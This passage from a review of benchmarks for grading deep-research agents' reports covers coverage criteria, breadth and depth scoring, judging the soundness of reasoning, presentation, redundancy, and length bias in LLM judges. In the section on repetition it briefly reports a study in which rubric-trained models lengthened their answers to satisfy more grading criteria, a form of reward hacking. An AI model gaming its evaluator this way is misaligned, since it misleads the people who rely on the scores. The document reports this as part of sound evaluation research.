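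They used these criteria to train a small language model, which scored 43.0 on DeepResearch Bench, 3.2 points more than the best comparable model. The other models differed in training data and methods, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of search. Ben Avraham and colleagues' outdated-report test is more direct evidence of that benefit.

### The outdated-report test

Ben Avraham and colleagues chose 20 requests whose answers change quickly, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States. For each request, the same agent wrote one report with information current as of December 2025 and two that simulated earlier knowledge, one without search results from after 1 January 2025 and the other without results from after 1 January 2024. The researchers then scored every report with Key-Information Coverage (KIC) and with the comprehensiveness dimension of DeepResearch Bench.

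| Request | KIC, current | KIC, Jan 2025 | KIC, Jan 2024 | Compr., current | Compr., Jan 2025 | Compr., Jan 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 | 79.35 | 44.80 | 22.34 | 50.02 | 50.04 | 44.81 |
| The current pope and his policies | 64.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 48.29 | 53.80 | 55.75 |
| TikTok's deadline | 95.83 | 50.00 | 16.58 | 48.61 | 51.67 | 43.71 |
| US Strategic Bitcoin Reserve | 81.33 | 33.00 | 11.44 | 48.34 | 79.21 | 82.53 |
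| Supply of GLP-1 drugs | 73.70 | 82.78 | 56.13 | 51.09 | 47.05 | 42.01 |

With knowledge cut off at January 2025, the average coverage score fell from 79.35 to 44.80, with drops on 18 of the 20 requests. The average comprehensiveness score stayed at about 50, falling on ten requests and rising on ten. It failed most clearly on the report about the pope, which scored higher for comprehensiveness when it was out of date.

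Individual results affect the averages. Without the request about the Bitcoin reserve, comprehensiveness would have fallen from 50.1 to 48.5 with the 2025 cutoff, which is still a very small drop. With the 2024 cutoff, the report on Sudan's civil war scored zero on every measure, which suggests the agent failed to produce a usable report. Without that request, the 2024 average for comprehensiveness would rise to about 47.

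The criteria for the TikTok request explain the difference. DeepResearch Bench requires the original deadline for selling TikTok's US business and the conditions for extending it. A report could give both without any recent information. Key-Information Coverage requires the deadline in force at the time, 23 January 2026, and the agreement that TikTok's owner had signed in mid-December.

Comprehensiveness is arguably meant to measure the range of topics, not whether the facts are current, and a benchmark can use criteria that name only topics if it checks separately for outdated facts. A manager who relied on the old report for a compliance decision would have the wrong deadline, and the comprehensiveness score would not reflect this error.

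Up-to-date criteria also have drawbacks. One item in the TikTok list requires the report to state that about a month remains until the deadline, which was true for only a few days. The agent therefore has to write new criteria for each round of grading, which makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. Another item requires the number of TikTok's American users, which seems much less important than the deadline. The score is the percentage of the 14 items that the report meets, so missing either one lowers it by about 7 points. Giving the most important facts more weight would fix this.

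### DRBench Pro: a tree of Wikipedia links

The sources of criteria described so far all produce a list, even if some group its items. In DRBench Pro, Huang and colleagues instead preserve the connections between topics to distinguish a report that touches on many aspects of a subject from one that pursues a few in detail.

The tasks start from 48 Wikipedia articles, such as those on the Cunard Line and the Bandung Conference. Claude Opus 4.8 follows links from each article and keeps those that seem relevant and useful for research, building a tree with the original article at its root. For each task, the model selects ten branches that form a coherent theme. Each branch begins with a topic linked directly to the root. That topic has up to five subtopics, each with up to five of its own, so a task can have as many as 310 links.

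Each link becomes one criterion, which tests whether the report covers the relationship between the two linked topics. Claude also writes a request on the tree's general theme without listing its topics, and the agent sees only this request. A check for 7,385 topic names in 24 requests found only eight.

About 80% of the criteria concern links at the third and most distant level. A flat count, which simply divides the number of covered links by the total, therefore depends mostly on remote details. Huang and colleagues calculate breadth and depth instead, beginning with the last topics and working back towards the root. For a topic *v*, let *x*(*v*) be 1 if the report fully covers the link leading to it and 0 otherwise. Partial coverage counts as 0. At the end of a chain, breadth and depth both equal *x*(*v*). For any earlier topic, breadth is:

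$$B(v) = 0.6\,x(v) + 0.4\,\bar{B}(v)$$

Here $\bar{B}(v)$ is the average breadth of the topic's subtopics. The breadth of the whole report is the unweighted average of its branches' breadths, so a branch with many links counts no more than one with few.

Depth is:

$$D(v) = 0.25\,x(v) + 0.75\,\hat{D}(v)\,[0.75 + 0.25\,x(v)]$$

In this formula, $\hat{D}(v)$ is a weighted average of the subtopics' depth. The deepest subtopic has a weight of 1, the next ½, the next ¼ and so on, so a report can do well by pursuing a few topics thoroughly. The term in square brackets reduces the credit for later links by a quarter if the report skips the link that leads to them. The depth of the whole report combines its branches with the same weights.

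The overall score is the geometric mean of the two, which penalises a report that is weak on either:

$$S = \sqrt{B \times D}$$

For a small example, imagine a tree about electric buses with three chains of three links each:

- electric bus → battery → cobalt → mining in the Congo
- electric bus → charger → local power grid → peak demand
- electric bus → diesel bus it replaces → exhaust fumes → asthma

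Report A covers the first link in every chain, and Report B covers only the battery chain, but in full. Both cover three of the nine links, but Report A has a breadth of 0.6 and a depth of 0.25, while Report B has a breadth of ⅓ and a depth of 0.57. Report B's breadth is ⅓ because it completely covers one of the three chains, and its depth is 1 ÷ (1 + ½ + ¼). The table also includes Report C, which covers only the last link of each chain.

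| Report | Flat coverage | Breadth | Depth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: first link of every chain | 33.3% | 60.0% | 25.0% | 38.7% |
| B: the whole battery chain | 33.3% | 33.3% | 57.1% | 43.6% |
| C: last link of every chain | 33.3% | 16.0% | 31.6% | 22.5% |

Report C does worst, which seems right, because it mentions Congolese mines and asthma without explaining what they have to do with buses. It is less obvious that Report B should beat Report A, since most councils would prefer a short treatment of all three subjects to an essay on batteries. The order also depends on the weights in the depth formula. If they were 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 0.25 and 0.75, Report A would score 49.0% and come first.

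Real agents differ in less extreme ways, so their ranking is more stable. Huang and colleagues changed the numbers in eight ways, including this one, and each new ranking of 16 agents had a correlation of at least 0.976 with the original. The scores also agree fairly well with human opinion. Three experts rated 72 reports, and their ratings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.83 with the overall score and 0.60 with flat coverage.

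### Results on DRBench Pro

Claude Opus 5 with web search had the highest overall coverage of the 16 agents, at 57.04%. The table shows the six best results and two lower ones.

| Agent | Overall | Breadth | Depth | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.04% | 53.09% | 61.91% | 5,273 |
| Grok 4.5 | 50.98% | 49.06% | 53.69% | 1,732 |
| o3 Deep Research | 49.45% | 45.77% | 54.32% | 5,298 |
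| Qwen3.8 Max, Wikipedia only | 47.94% | 46.62% | 50.37% | 2,302 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.80% | 43.13% | 53.96% | 4,447 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 46.06% | 40.00% | 54.08% | 8,987 |
| Qwen3.8 Max, web search | 36.53% | 31.08% | 44.09% | 3,091 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Wikipedia only | 32.00% | 30.43% | 34.82% | 630 |

Separate scores for breadth and depth show differences that are not visible in the overall score. Perplexity's agent scores slightly higher than Grok 4.5 on depth but 9 points lower on breadth. It writes five times as much, so it seems to use the extra space to develop a few subjects.

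Qwen3.8 Max scored 11 points higher in the researchers' own framework, which searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia, than with its normal web search. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two set-ups explore a subject. But the criteria also come from Wikipedia, so an agent that reads nothing else may have an advantage. An agent that bases its report on company accounts or scientific papers could write a more useful report but cover fewer of the links.

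The winner, Claude Opus 5, also comes from the same family as the model that built the benchmark. Huang and colleagues therefore had a Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, rebuild ten of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 still had the highest average, but its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6, and the two had almost the same average rank. Ten tasks are too few to be sure, but the model that writes the criteria probably does influence the result.

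The coverage score is better for comparing agents than for deciding whether a particular report is complete. The researchers reviewed all 144 requests by hand and judged them worth researching and answerable from public sources, but that doesn't show that a reader would expect every link in the tree. An overall coverage of 57% therefore doesn't mean that the report left out 43% of what a reader needed.

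### Coverage and length

Longer reports tend to score higher for coverage because they have more room for expected content. Wang and colleagues' figures for RubricAtlas imply that a report twice as long as another on the same task scores about 6 points higher with one LLM judge and 4 with the other. Irrelevant padding did not detectably raise scores, so the gain presumably comes mostly from additional content on the subject. But the padding test was too small to rule out an increase of less than about 3 points, and it did not include on-topic text that adds no information.

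Huang and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly by asking seven models for reports of about 1,200 words on 24 of their tasks. Qwen3.8 Max had to cut its reports by almost half, and its score fell from 49.1% to 43.3%. Gemma 4 wrote more than before, and its score rose from 32.1% to 34.0%. The top three models were the same as before, but in a different order. Length therefore explains some of the gaps between models but not all, since Qwen3.8 Max still scored 5 points more than DeepSeek V4 Pro at nearly the same length.

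Length matters most when the user has set a limit. A ten-page report on buses can't cover 300 links, and an agent that tries to will either exceed the limit or reduce each point to a few words. The grader should shorten the list of expected content to what a good report could cover in ten pages, and keep the page limit as a separate criterion.

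## Judging the depth of the analysis

After checking that a report covers the right subjects, a grader judges how well it analyzes them. Many benchmarks call this depth, but researchers use the word in at least three senses.

Sometimes depth means the amount of detail. Ben Avraham and colleagues list the criteria that a language model wrote for the TikTok request under the rules of DeepResearch Bench. One criterion for comprehensiveness calls for a summary of earlier attempts to regulate TikTok because this "provides depth". In this sense, adding the battery capacity and charging speed of every model on the market would make the bus report deeper.

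DRBench Pro measures another kind of depth, the length of a chain of related facts, such as the one from batteries to cobalt to mining in the Congo.

In the four-group scheme, analytical depth means the quality of the reasoning. The bus report would be deep if it showed that electric buses cost less only on busy routes, where each bus drives far enough for the savings on energy to cover its higher price. The council could then use its own timetable to check whether its buses drive that far.

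Some benchmarks score depth separately from detail, because a long report full of technical data may contain no argument and a two-line calculation may be enough to answer the question. *DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with tasks built around users' own files, has separate scores for "Depth Quality" and "Information Recall".

### Originality and soundness

Benchmarks that grade reasoning use different standards for it. Some give the most weight to originality (telling readers something they would not have worked out for themselves), and others to soundness (drawing conclusions that follow from the evidence).

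| Benchmark and label | What the judge looks for | What it mainly rewards |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench, insight/depth | Deep analysis of causes, impacts and trends | Originality |
| DeepResearch Bench II, analysis | Analytical points from a published expert report | Agreement with the expert |
| LiveResearchBench, analysis depth | Causal chains, implications, criticism, use of evidence, density of insight | Mostly originality |
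| ResearchRubrics, synthesis of information | Whatever the experts specified for the task | Depends on the criterion |
| CompareDR, reasoning | Analytical depth, stated assumptions, valid inferences | Soundness |
| CompareDR, synthesis | Integration of findings and their value for the task | Usefulness |

Du and colleagues define insight in one line that ends with "providing valuable insights". For the TikTok request, the criteria based on this definition require a list of events to watch and scenarios that combine legal, political and business factors. These criteria mostly test whether the report contains a certain kind of analysis.

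The criteria for depth don't measure whether the analysis starts from current facts. In the outdated-report test by Ben Avraham and colleagues, the average insight score was 50.5 for current reports and 48.8 for reports with nothing from after 1 January 2025. The TikTok report's score rose from 53.7 to 60.9 when the report was out of date.

The criteria in DeepResearch Bench II state the expert's answer, so a report earns points for reaching the expert's conclusions but not for reaching others, even if they are original and sound.

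Sharma and colleagues say their rubrics assess "reasoning soundness", but what the synthesis category rewards depends on how each criterion is worded. For example, the invented bus rubric has the synthesis criterion "compares lifetime costs under stated fuel and electricity prices". A report can meet it by making the comparison, even if its recommendation doesn't follow from the result.

The definition in LiveResearchBench is more detailed. Wang and colleagues have the judge score five aspects:

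- how far the report breaks ideas down into specific causes
- whether it explores trade-offs and wider implications
- whether it questions assumptions and weighs alternatives
- whether its evidence advances the argument
- how much of the text is analysis rather than filler

Of the five criteria, questioning assumptions comes closest to testing whether the analysis is sound. But none of them requires the judge to check that a causal chain is right, and the prompt explicitly excludes factual correctness and consistency. A report could therefore score well with a detailed but mistaken explanation.

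Wu and colleagues separate the two qualities most clearly, although their second label concerns usefulness more than originality. Scoring them separately shows differences between agents. GPT Researcher and Gemini Deep Research scored almost the same for reasoning (36.4 and 35.5), but GPT Researcher scored 46.8 for synthesis and Gemini 27.7. Meituan's agent, LongCat, came first on both dimensions, though some of the researchers work at Meituan.

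An invented passage from the bus report shows how originality and soundness can diverge:

> When the neighbouring town switched to electric buses, ridership rose by 12% in a year. Passengers clearly value a quiet ride, so the council should include the extra fares in the return on the batteries. Keeping the diesel buses would cost more, because more passengers switch to driving with every year of delay.

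The passage is quite original. It connects engine noise with income from fares, which the council may not have considered, and turns a question about costs into one about passengers. But the argument is weak. It uses the word "clearly" without giving any evidence that passengers care about noise, and the neighbouring town may have added routes or cut fares in the same year.

A second passage has the opposite qualities:

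> An electric bus costs €200,000 more than a diesel one and saves €16,000 a year on energy and repairs. The town keeps its buses for 12 years, so at current prices it would recover €192,000 of the extra cost.

Anyone with the figures could have written this passage, but its conclusion follows from them. A judge using DeepResearch Bench's definition of insight would probably prefer the first passage, while a judge using CompareDR's definition of reasoning would probably prefer the second.

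A grader who cares about both originality and evidence should use a separate criterion for each. One could be "identifies an important consequence that the council did not mention", and another "gives evidence for every causal claim on which the recommendation depends". The second should get more weight when the report supports a large purchase, because an original but poorly supported argument could lead the council to buy the wrong fleet.

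### A scale or a comparison

DeepResearch Bench grades insight on a scale, using criteria made for the task. The best and worst of the four deep-research agents were 13 points apart on insight, a wider gap than on any other dimension, so the method distinguishes between them.

However, writing the criteria in advance can turn a test of insight into another test of coverage. If the criteria for the bus report call for a forecast of electricity prices and an analysis of local politics, the judge looks for those two things. The report gets no credit under these criteria for an unexpected but important point, such as that the depot will flood more often by 2032.

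Comparing two reports makes it easier to credit unexpected points. Wu and colleagues grade reasoning and synthesis only by comparing reports, using 165 guidelines across 40 tasks. The guidelines specify what to compare, such as how well each report supports its forecast, but don't require a particular analysis.

A judge reading two long reports can easily lose track of their arguments, so a language model first maps each report. The map shows the report's main lines of analysis, the claims and conditions in each, and which claims support which, with links to the original passages. For each guideline, the model finds the relevant passages in both reports and notes the important differences. The judge then chooses one of five verdicts, from clearly worse to clearly better, and judges again with the reports in the opposite order. If a verdict depends on a doubtful premise, the judge can request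 a check against the cited page or the web.

In the test with deliberate revisions, this method was also more accurate than pointwise scoring when the revision targeted reasoning. The map is its weak point, because an argument that the language model fails to extract may never reach the judge.

### DeepEval: a different method for each criterion

LiveResearchBench combines several methods in a suite named DeepEval. Wang and colleagues argue that no single method suits every criterion, because some criteria concern individual sentences and others the whole report.

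| Criterion | How the judge grades it |
|---|---|
| Presentation and organization | Ten yes/no questions, the same for every report |
| Coverage and comprehensiveness | Yes/no questions written for the task |
| Factual and logical consistency | A count of contradictions |
| Citation association | A count of claims without a proper citation |
| Citation accuracy | A check of each cited page |
| Analysis depth | A comparison with a baseline report |

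The researchers chose yes/no questions and error counts after preliminary experiments, then compared the results with human judgments. These methods make the judge look for something specific, unlike the single overall rating the researchers had rejected. A report scores 100 for consistency if it has no contradictions, 90 if it has one or two, and 10 if it has 18 or more.

Neither counting errors nor using a checklist measures depth very well, because a shallow report may contain no errors and a checklist can't anticipate every good argument. Comparing two reports avoids both problems, though the judge still scores each one, giving up to 5 points for each of the five aspects. A report wins if its total out of 25 is more than one point higher, and otherwise the two tie. The judge grades each pair in both orders. The prompt excludes correctness, coverage, presentation, citations and length,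 so that a report can't win on depth for being longer or better formatted.

The baseline is Open Deep Research, an open-source agent, and each system's score is the share of comparisons it wins against that baseline, excluding ties. Only Gemini Deep Research and Deerflow+, the researchers' improved version of another open-source agent, clearly beat the baseline. OpenAI's o3 agent wrote very long reports but often failed to synthesize its sources. Wang and colleagues conclude that most systems are "deep searchers" rather than deep researchers.

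A win rate doesn't measure the size of the difference, so a system that wins every comparison by two points gets the same win rate as one that wins every comparison by ten. GPT-5 is also both one of the two judges and the model behind Open Deep Research and Deerflow+. Language models tend to favour their own writing, which could have helped these two agents against the others.

The evidence that humans agree with the judges is also partly indirect. For depth, Wang and colleagues took 40 comparisons on which three candidate judges disagreed and had an expert read the judges' explanations. The expert preferred the verdict of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or both in 92.5% of cases. This supports the choice of those two models, but it doesn't show how often their combined verdict matches the expert's own. On 40 other comparisons, where all three judges agreed, the expert reached the same verdict 95%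 of the time.

### ReportLogic: checking the argument step by step

*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) grades soundness more directly. It uses eight checks, in three layers, to test whether a reader can trace the report's argument, understand each step and verify the conclusions. The table applies these checks to the bus report.

| Layer | Check | Question about the bus report |
|---|---|---|
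| Organization | Task alignment and clear claim | Does it commit to a recommendation? |
| Organization | Global coherence | Does every section help to support the recommendation? |
| Organization | Internal consistency | Is the price of a bus the same throughout? |
| Flow | Concept introduction and transitions | Does it explain what depot charging is before relying on it? |
| Flow | Local coherence | Does each step follow from the one before? |
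| Argument | Sufficient and relevant evidence | Do operators' figures support the claimed savings? |
| Argument | Warrants and causal reasoning | Does it explain why the town could expect the same savings? |
| Argument | Qualifiers and counterpoints | Does it state when diesel would be cheaper? |

The argument layer draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided practical arguments into parts. In the bus report, the claim might be that the town will save €16,000 a year on each bus. The grounds are that a neighbouring town saved that much. The warrant, which connects the two, is that both towns have similar routes and pay similar energy prices. A report that leaves out the warrant may still be right, but the reader can't tell whether the comparison is fair.

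Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave factual accuracy out of their eight checks. A report could pass all eight with a false figure from the neighbouring town, so a grader needs to check the facts separately.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet reads the request and the two reports being compared. For each check, it then writes a question about these reports, points to the relevant passages and gives examples of good and bad answers. Three trained annotators then choose the better report by majority vote.

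Zhao and colleagues tested how much this guidance helps by measuring agreement between the annotators, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.37 without guidance, 0.67 with general definitions of the eight checks and 0.71 with guidance written for the pair. Most of the improvement came from the general definitions, which take almost no effort to write.

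Higher agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts are better, because the guidance points all three annotators to the same passages and they could all miss the same flaw elsewhere. They also agreed much less on internal consistency than on the other checks, scoring 0.42 even with the most specific guidance. This may be because a contradiction can involve two passages many pages apart.

The researchers also trained a language model, LogicJudge, to apply the checks. On each of three datasets, it matched the human verdict in 73–75% of comparisons, at most 3 points more than the best general-purpose model. Giving a model more time to reason before its verdict didn't reliably help. On one dataset, it reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with people from 74% to 42%.

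A further experiment suggests why judges struggle with arguments. Zhao and colleagues inserted a flaw into each of 300 examples, violating one of the eight checks. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, was relatively likely to prefer the flawed report when the flaw was a missing warrant or a gap between neighbouring statements. The researchers suspect that such models fill in the missing step and then judge the repaired argument. An expert who already knows why two towns are comparable could likewise fail to notice that a report doesn't explain it.

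The researchers also tested surface changes that left the logic intact. Extra length misled the judges most consistently, and the mere appearance of evidence and changes to the structure also misled some of them. Telling judges to ignore length, as LiveResearchBench does, may therefore not be enough.

### Reasoning Quality: testing an argument against outside evidence

A judge that reads only the report can find a missing step, but it may not notice that a premise is false or that the report ignores strong evidence against its conclusion. DREAM, by Ben Avraham and colleagues, includes a measure called Reasoning Quality that gives the judge access to outside evidence.

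An agent first researches the request and writes several difficult, open-ended questions about it. Each question comes with a validation plan, which sets out what reasoning to extract from the report, what to look up elsewhere and how to compare the two. A second agent follows the plans, using tools such as web search and GitHub. It starts from 10 points and deducts points for logical gaps, unsupported inferences and ignored counter-evidence.

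For the bus report, one question could be whether electric buses would still cost less if electricity prices rose. Under the plan, the judge would find the price assumed in the report, look up current tariffs and forecasts, and check whether the recommendation holds across that range. Suppose the report relies on a cheap night tariff that the supplier has withdrawn. It might still pass ReportLogic's checks, because the calculation is complete and consistent, but it should lose points on Reasoning Quality.

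This makes the measure more demanding and harder to interpret. An agent can score low because it reasons badly or because it reasoned well from a false premise, and a developer would fix these problems differently.

People rated the questions and plans 0.70 out of 1 on average when a language model wrote them in one step, 0.84 when an agent worked through several steps, and 0.93 when the agent could also search. Working in several steps therefore raised the rating more than adding search did, whereas search accounted for most of the gain in the criteria for key information. Perhaps a good test of an argument depends more on planning than on recent facts.

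An LLM judge can still answer good questions badly. Han and colleagues warn that LLM judges may miss errors that only a subject expert would recognise. Search can supply a current electricity tariff, but it may not help a judge notice that a cost model leaves out battery wear.

Ben Avraham and colleagues used the measure to grade three open-source agents on tasks from three benchmarks. Smolagents Open Deep Research scored 69.2 out of 100, LangChain's Open Deep Research 57.3 and Tongyi Deep Research 45.5. LangChain's agent beat Tongyi's on reasoning although a smaller share of its claims were true, so the measure captures something besides factual correctness.

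### The flaw-injection test

Ben Avraham and colleagues tested whether Reasoning Quality detects bad arguments in well-written reports, using ten requests that require several steps of reasoning. One is about how a 10% price cut would affect an online shop's sales next month, and another is about how climate change will affect crop yields in major exporting countries over 20 years.

For each request, the Smolagents agent wrote two reports from the same source material. One had a sound structure and properly supported claims. The other was just as fluent but contained deliberate flaws:

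- causal claims without support
- circular arguments, which assume what they should prove
- false equivalences, which treat unlike things as alike
- evidence selected to favour one side

For instance, a flawed report on the price cut might argue that sales will rise because customers respond to discounts, and that customers respond to discounts because sales rise when prices fall.

The researchers graded all 20 reports with both Reasoning Quality and DeepResearch Bench's scoring method. The flawed reports scored about 40% lower than the sound ones on Reasoning Quality, but only about 9% lower with DeepResearch Bench's method. Several flawed reports scored higher than their sound versions with DeepResearch Bench's method.

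The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Ten pairs are a small sample, and one agent wrote all the reports. The researchers also tested their own measure, using flaws that closely match the faults it deducts points for. Unsupported claims appear in both lists, and selecting evidence that favours one side usually means ignoring counter-evidence.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable either. DeepResearch Bench divides a report's score by the sum of that score and the reference report's score, which makes differences look smaller. If a report that scored the same as the reference loses 40% of its own score, the published figure falls from 50 to 37.5, a drop of 25%. By the same calculation, a published drop of 9% corresponds to a loss of about 17% in the report's own score. DeepResearch Bench's total also includes readability, which the researchers deliberately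 preserved in the flawed reports.

These differences can explain part of the gap, but not why some flawed reports scored higher than sound ones. A grader who needs to detect bad arguments should therefore not rely on DeepResearch Bench's score alone.

It is less clear how far a grader can rely on Reasoning Quality. Deliberate flaws may be easier for an agent to detect than the mistakes deep-research agents make on their own. The test also included no reports with sound but unusual arguments, so it doesn't show how often the measure deducts points from a correct report.

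## Judging the presentation

After judging a report's content, a grader judges how well the report communicates it. Most benchmarks include clear structure and fluent sentences in their criteria for presentation, but the other criteria vary between benchmarks.

DeepResearch Bench scores readability, which covers structure, language and ease of understanding. Ben Avraham and colleagues also mention the use of headings. Sharma and colleagues include tone and suitability for the audience, so unexplained engineering jargon would count against a report for town councillors. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) scores the order and flow of sections (coherence) separately from the language (clarity).

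| Feature | Counted as presentation | Counted as something else |
|---|---|---|
| Order of sections | DeepResearch Bench; Ben Avraham and colleagues; Fan and colleagues | Han and colleagues: a separate dimension for structure |
| Tone | Sharma and colleagues; *DRACO*, which requires objectivity | Sharma and colleagues: instruction following, if the user specified a tone |
| Format | Han and colleagues: "report format" | Sharma and colleagues: instruction following; Ben Avraham and colleagues: task compliance |
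| Repetition | Fan and colleagues: part of clarity | Fan and colleagues: also a separate redundancy score |

Tables and figures are harder to classify because some judges see them without their original layout or don't see them at all. Fan and colleagues grade text and tables but leave out images and charts. The human-graded reports published with DeepResearch Bench are plain text without their original layout. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* therefore adds 640 reports in their original word-processor format.

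The choice of definition affects which agents seem to write well. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* gives presentation scores for the same four agents on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark and label | Gemini | ChatGPT | Claude | LongCat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench, readability | 49.28 | 51.51 | 51.35 | 49.96 |
| DeepResearch Bench II, presentation | 84.81 | 86.98 | 81.02 | 83.13 |
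| ResearchRubrics, communication | 59.64 | 64.24 | 53.33 | 60.00 |
| Meituan's own benchmark, presentation | 21.35 | 74.64 | 53.20 | 52.99 |

The scales differ, so only the rankings can be compared across rows. ChatGPT ranks first in all four rows, but Claude ranks second in two and last in the other two. A developer who relied on one benchmark could reach the wrong conclusion about whether Claude's writing needs work.

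### Requested format

Han and colleagues' items on "report format" presumably test the general conventions of a report, because they are the same for every task.

A format that the user requests is better graded as an instruction than as presentation. If the council asks for a table of costs and the report has none, the report fails to follow an instruction, however well it reads. A cost table without units is a fault of presentation. A grader who lists "includes a table of costs" under both instruction following and presentation deducts points twice if the table is missing.

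Instruction following and communication can also favour different agents. In Meituan's results for ResearchRubrics, Claude beat LongCat on instruction following by 74.22 to 66.27 but lost on communication by 53.33 to 60.00. Moving the format criteria from one category to the other could therefore change how the two agents compare in each.

### Writing Quality, item by item

DREAM measures presentation with a score called Writing Quality. An LLM judge scores ten items for each report, using the same descriptions for every task. The items form three dimensions, each scored from 0 to 100, and the overall score is the average of the three.

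| Dimension | Item | What the judge looks for | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and Content | Main idea clarity | A focused central idea that fits the question | 8.3% |
| Ideas and Content | Detail relevance | Details that support the main idea | 8.3% |
| Ideas and Content | Information density | Important, non-obvious and specific content | 8.3% |
| Ideas and Content | Conceptual synthesis | Contrasts, causes and effects, common themes | 8.3% |
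| Organization | Heading structure | Headings that reflect real divisions in the content | 10% |
| Organization | Bullet grouping logic | Related points grouped together | 13.3% |
| Organization | Structural coherence | A logical order without abrupt shifts | 10% |
| Sentence Fluency | Rhythm and variety | Sentences of varied length and structure | 10% |
| Sentence Fluency | Transition smoothness | Natural links between sentences | 10% |
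| Sentence Fluency | Readability and flow | Prose that takes little effort to follow | 13.3% |

Ben Avraham and colleagues define presentation quality as independent of correctness and depth, yet a third of the score comes from Ideas and Content, and half of that third is for information density and conceptual synthesis. The description of synthesis given to the judge includes the phrase "rewards insight, not just content", which is close to the definition of analytical depth.

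Suppose the bus report scores 80 on every item except information density and synthesis, where it scores 20 because it only lists well-known facts. That lowers its Ideas and Content score to 50 and its Writing Quality score from 80 to 70, even though no sentence is hard to read. It will probably also lose points under analytical depth for the same reason.

Presentation can't be judged entirely separately from content, since a judge has to understand the content to decide whether a heading fits it. But this takes much less understanding than deciding whether the content is insightful.

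The wording of the items is also a problem, because several descriptions refer to a "section summary" and its bullet points, as if the researchers had written them for outlines. Bullet grouping accounts for 13.3% of the total, but its description doesn't include a way to score a report in continuous prose. No item covers tone, tables or figures.

Writing Quality was the only DREAM measure on which the ranking of agents changed with the judge model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the agents more similar scores than DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 did.

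### Scoring repetition

Deep-research agents often repeat themselves, for example by using the same source in several sections with slightly different wording. Fan and colleagues argue that a judge who reads the whole report tends to miss this, so they compare paragraphs directly with each other.

To measure redundancy, a judge scores pairs of paragraphs from 0 (almost everything repeated) to 4 (almost nothing repeated), and the redundancy score is the average. The pairs exclude the report's first and last paragraphs, because an introduction and a conclusion may reasonably repeat the main points. Paraphrased arguments and reused data count as repetition, but extending an earlier point does not.

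One rule in the judge's instructions conflicts with a sample answer. Under the rule, using the same example to explain different concepts isn't repetition. But in the sample answer, two paragraphs lose a point because both mention the Boston Marathon, one to discuss physical endurance and the other mental resilience.

Fan and colleagues tested four commercial agents on 100 requests in August and September 2025:

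| Agent | Average length in tokens | Redundancy score (higher is better) | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1,245 | 3.71 | 3.46 |
| Qwen | 5,467 | 3.50 | 3.33 |
| OpenAI | 6,918 | 3.52 | 3.43 |
| Gemini | 9,235 | 3.15 | 3.50 |

Gemini's reports were the most repetitive but scored highest for clarity, even though the instructions for grading clarity require a report without redundancy. This supports the view that judges miss repetition when they grade a whole report at once.

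The method works less well for long reports. To limit the cost, the judge compares at most 30 pairs of paragraphs, while a report with 40 paragraphs between the first and last has 780. If three of those paragraphs make the same point, a random sample of 30 pairs has an 11% chance of including any two of them. Comparing all 780 pairs wouldn't help much, because three scores of 0 would lower the average only from 4 to 3.98. The score can therefore reveal repetition throughout a report, but not that the report explains its main point three times.

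### Why repetition can help coverage

A coverage criterion gives an agent no reason to avoid repetition. If the bus report states the cost of chargers in the summary, the budget and the depot section, the council has to read about it three times, but the judge has three chances to find it. Each version may also add a detail that satisfies another criterion.

Repeating text word for word doesn't seem to earn points. When Wang and colleagues made RubricAtlas reports 40% longer by duplicating paragraphs, the completeness score rose by 0.5 points with one judge and not at all with the other, both within the margin of error. Restatements that add new details might have more effect, but they didn't test this.

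Training on such criteria may also encourage long answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length had almost no relationship with meeting the criteria that require something to be absent. These relationships are only correlations, and the answers were much shorter than research reports.

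Editing can remove repetition without losing the content. Meituan's agent writes its sections separately, and in a report on investment theory two sections described the same finding about market risk. An editing step kept the full account in one section and replaced the other with a brief mention and a cross-reference. (The cross-reference pointed to "S1.5", a number that didn't appear in the final headings.)

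Meituan also compared edited reports with their unedited drafts on small sets of tasks. After three rounds of editing, readability preference averaged 53.96, where 50 means no difference from the draft. Scores on DeepResearch Bench II fell from 55.87 to 55.15 after one round but reached 58.38 after three. In these tests, editing therefore made reports slightly more readable without a lasting loss of content.

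### Do judges favour longer reports?

A judge may prefer a longer report because it contains more useful content, or because the length itself is impressive. Only the second reason is a bias, and a simple correlation between length and the judge's preference doesn't show which reason applies.

Among research reports, length and quality are often only weakly correlated. Han and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.02) across 800 reports. *Caesar* (2026), which tests agents on creative research questions, reports a correlation of 0.47 across all agents but −0.13 among deep-research agents alone. Deep-research agents write longer and better answers than simpler agents, so combining the two groups makes length look more valuable than it is.

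Sharma and colleagues found that longer reports scored higher on ResearchRubrics, but they point out that these reports meet more criteria. That fits the coverage results in RubricAtlas.

These correlations don't rule out a bias toward length, because judges could reward length even as long reports lose points for other faults. In ReportLogic, extra text that left the argument unchanged did mislead judges. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* also describes a 12,000-token report on simulating an electric field in chemistry. The report gave only a few sentences to the user's main difficulty, the unknown orientation of the molecule. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while human experts gave it 5.87.

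Fan and colleagues suspect the opposite bias, against long reports. Gemini's reports were the longest and scored lowest for overall quality, despite good scores for comprehensiveness and insight, so the judge may have penalised their length. But they also scored lowest for coherence and redundancy, and those weaknesses would justify a lower overall score.

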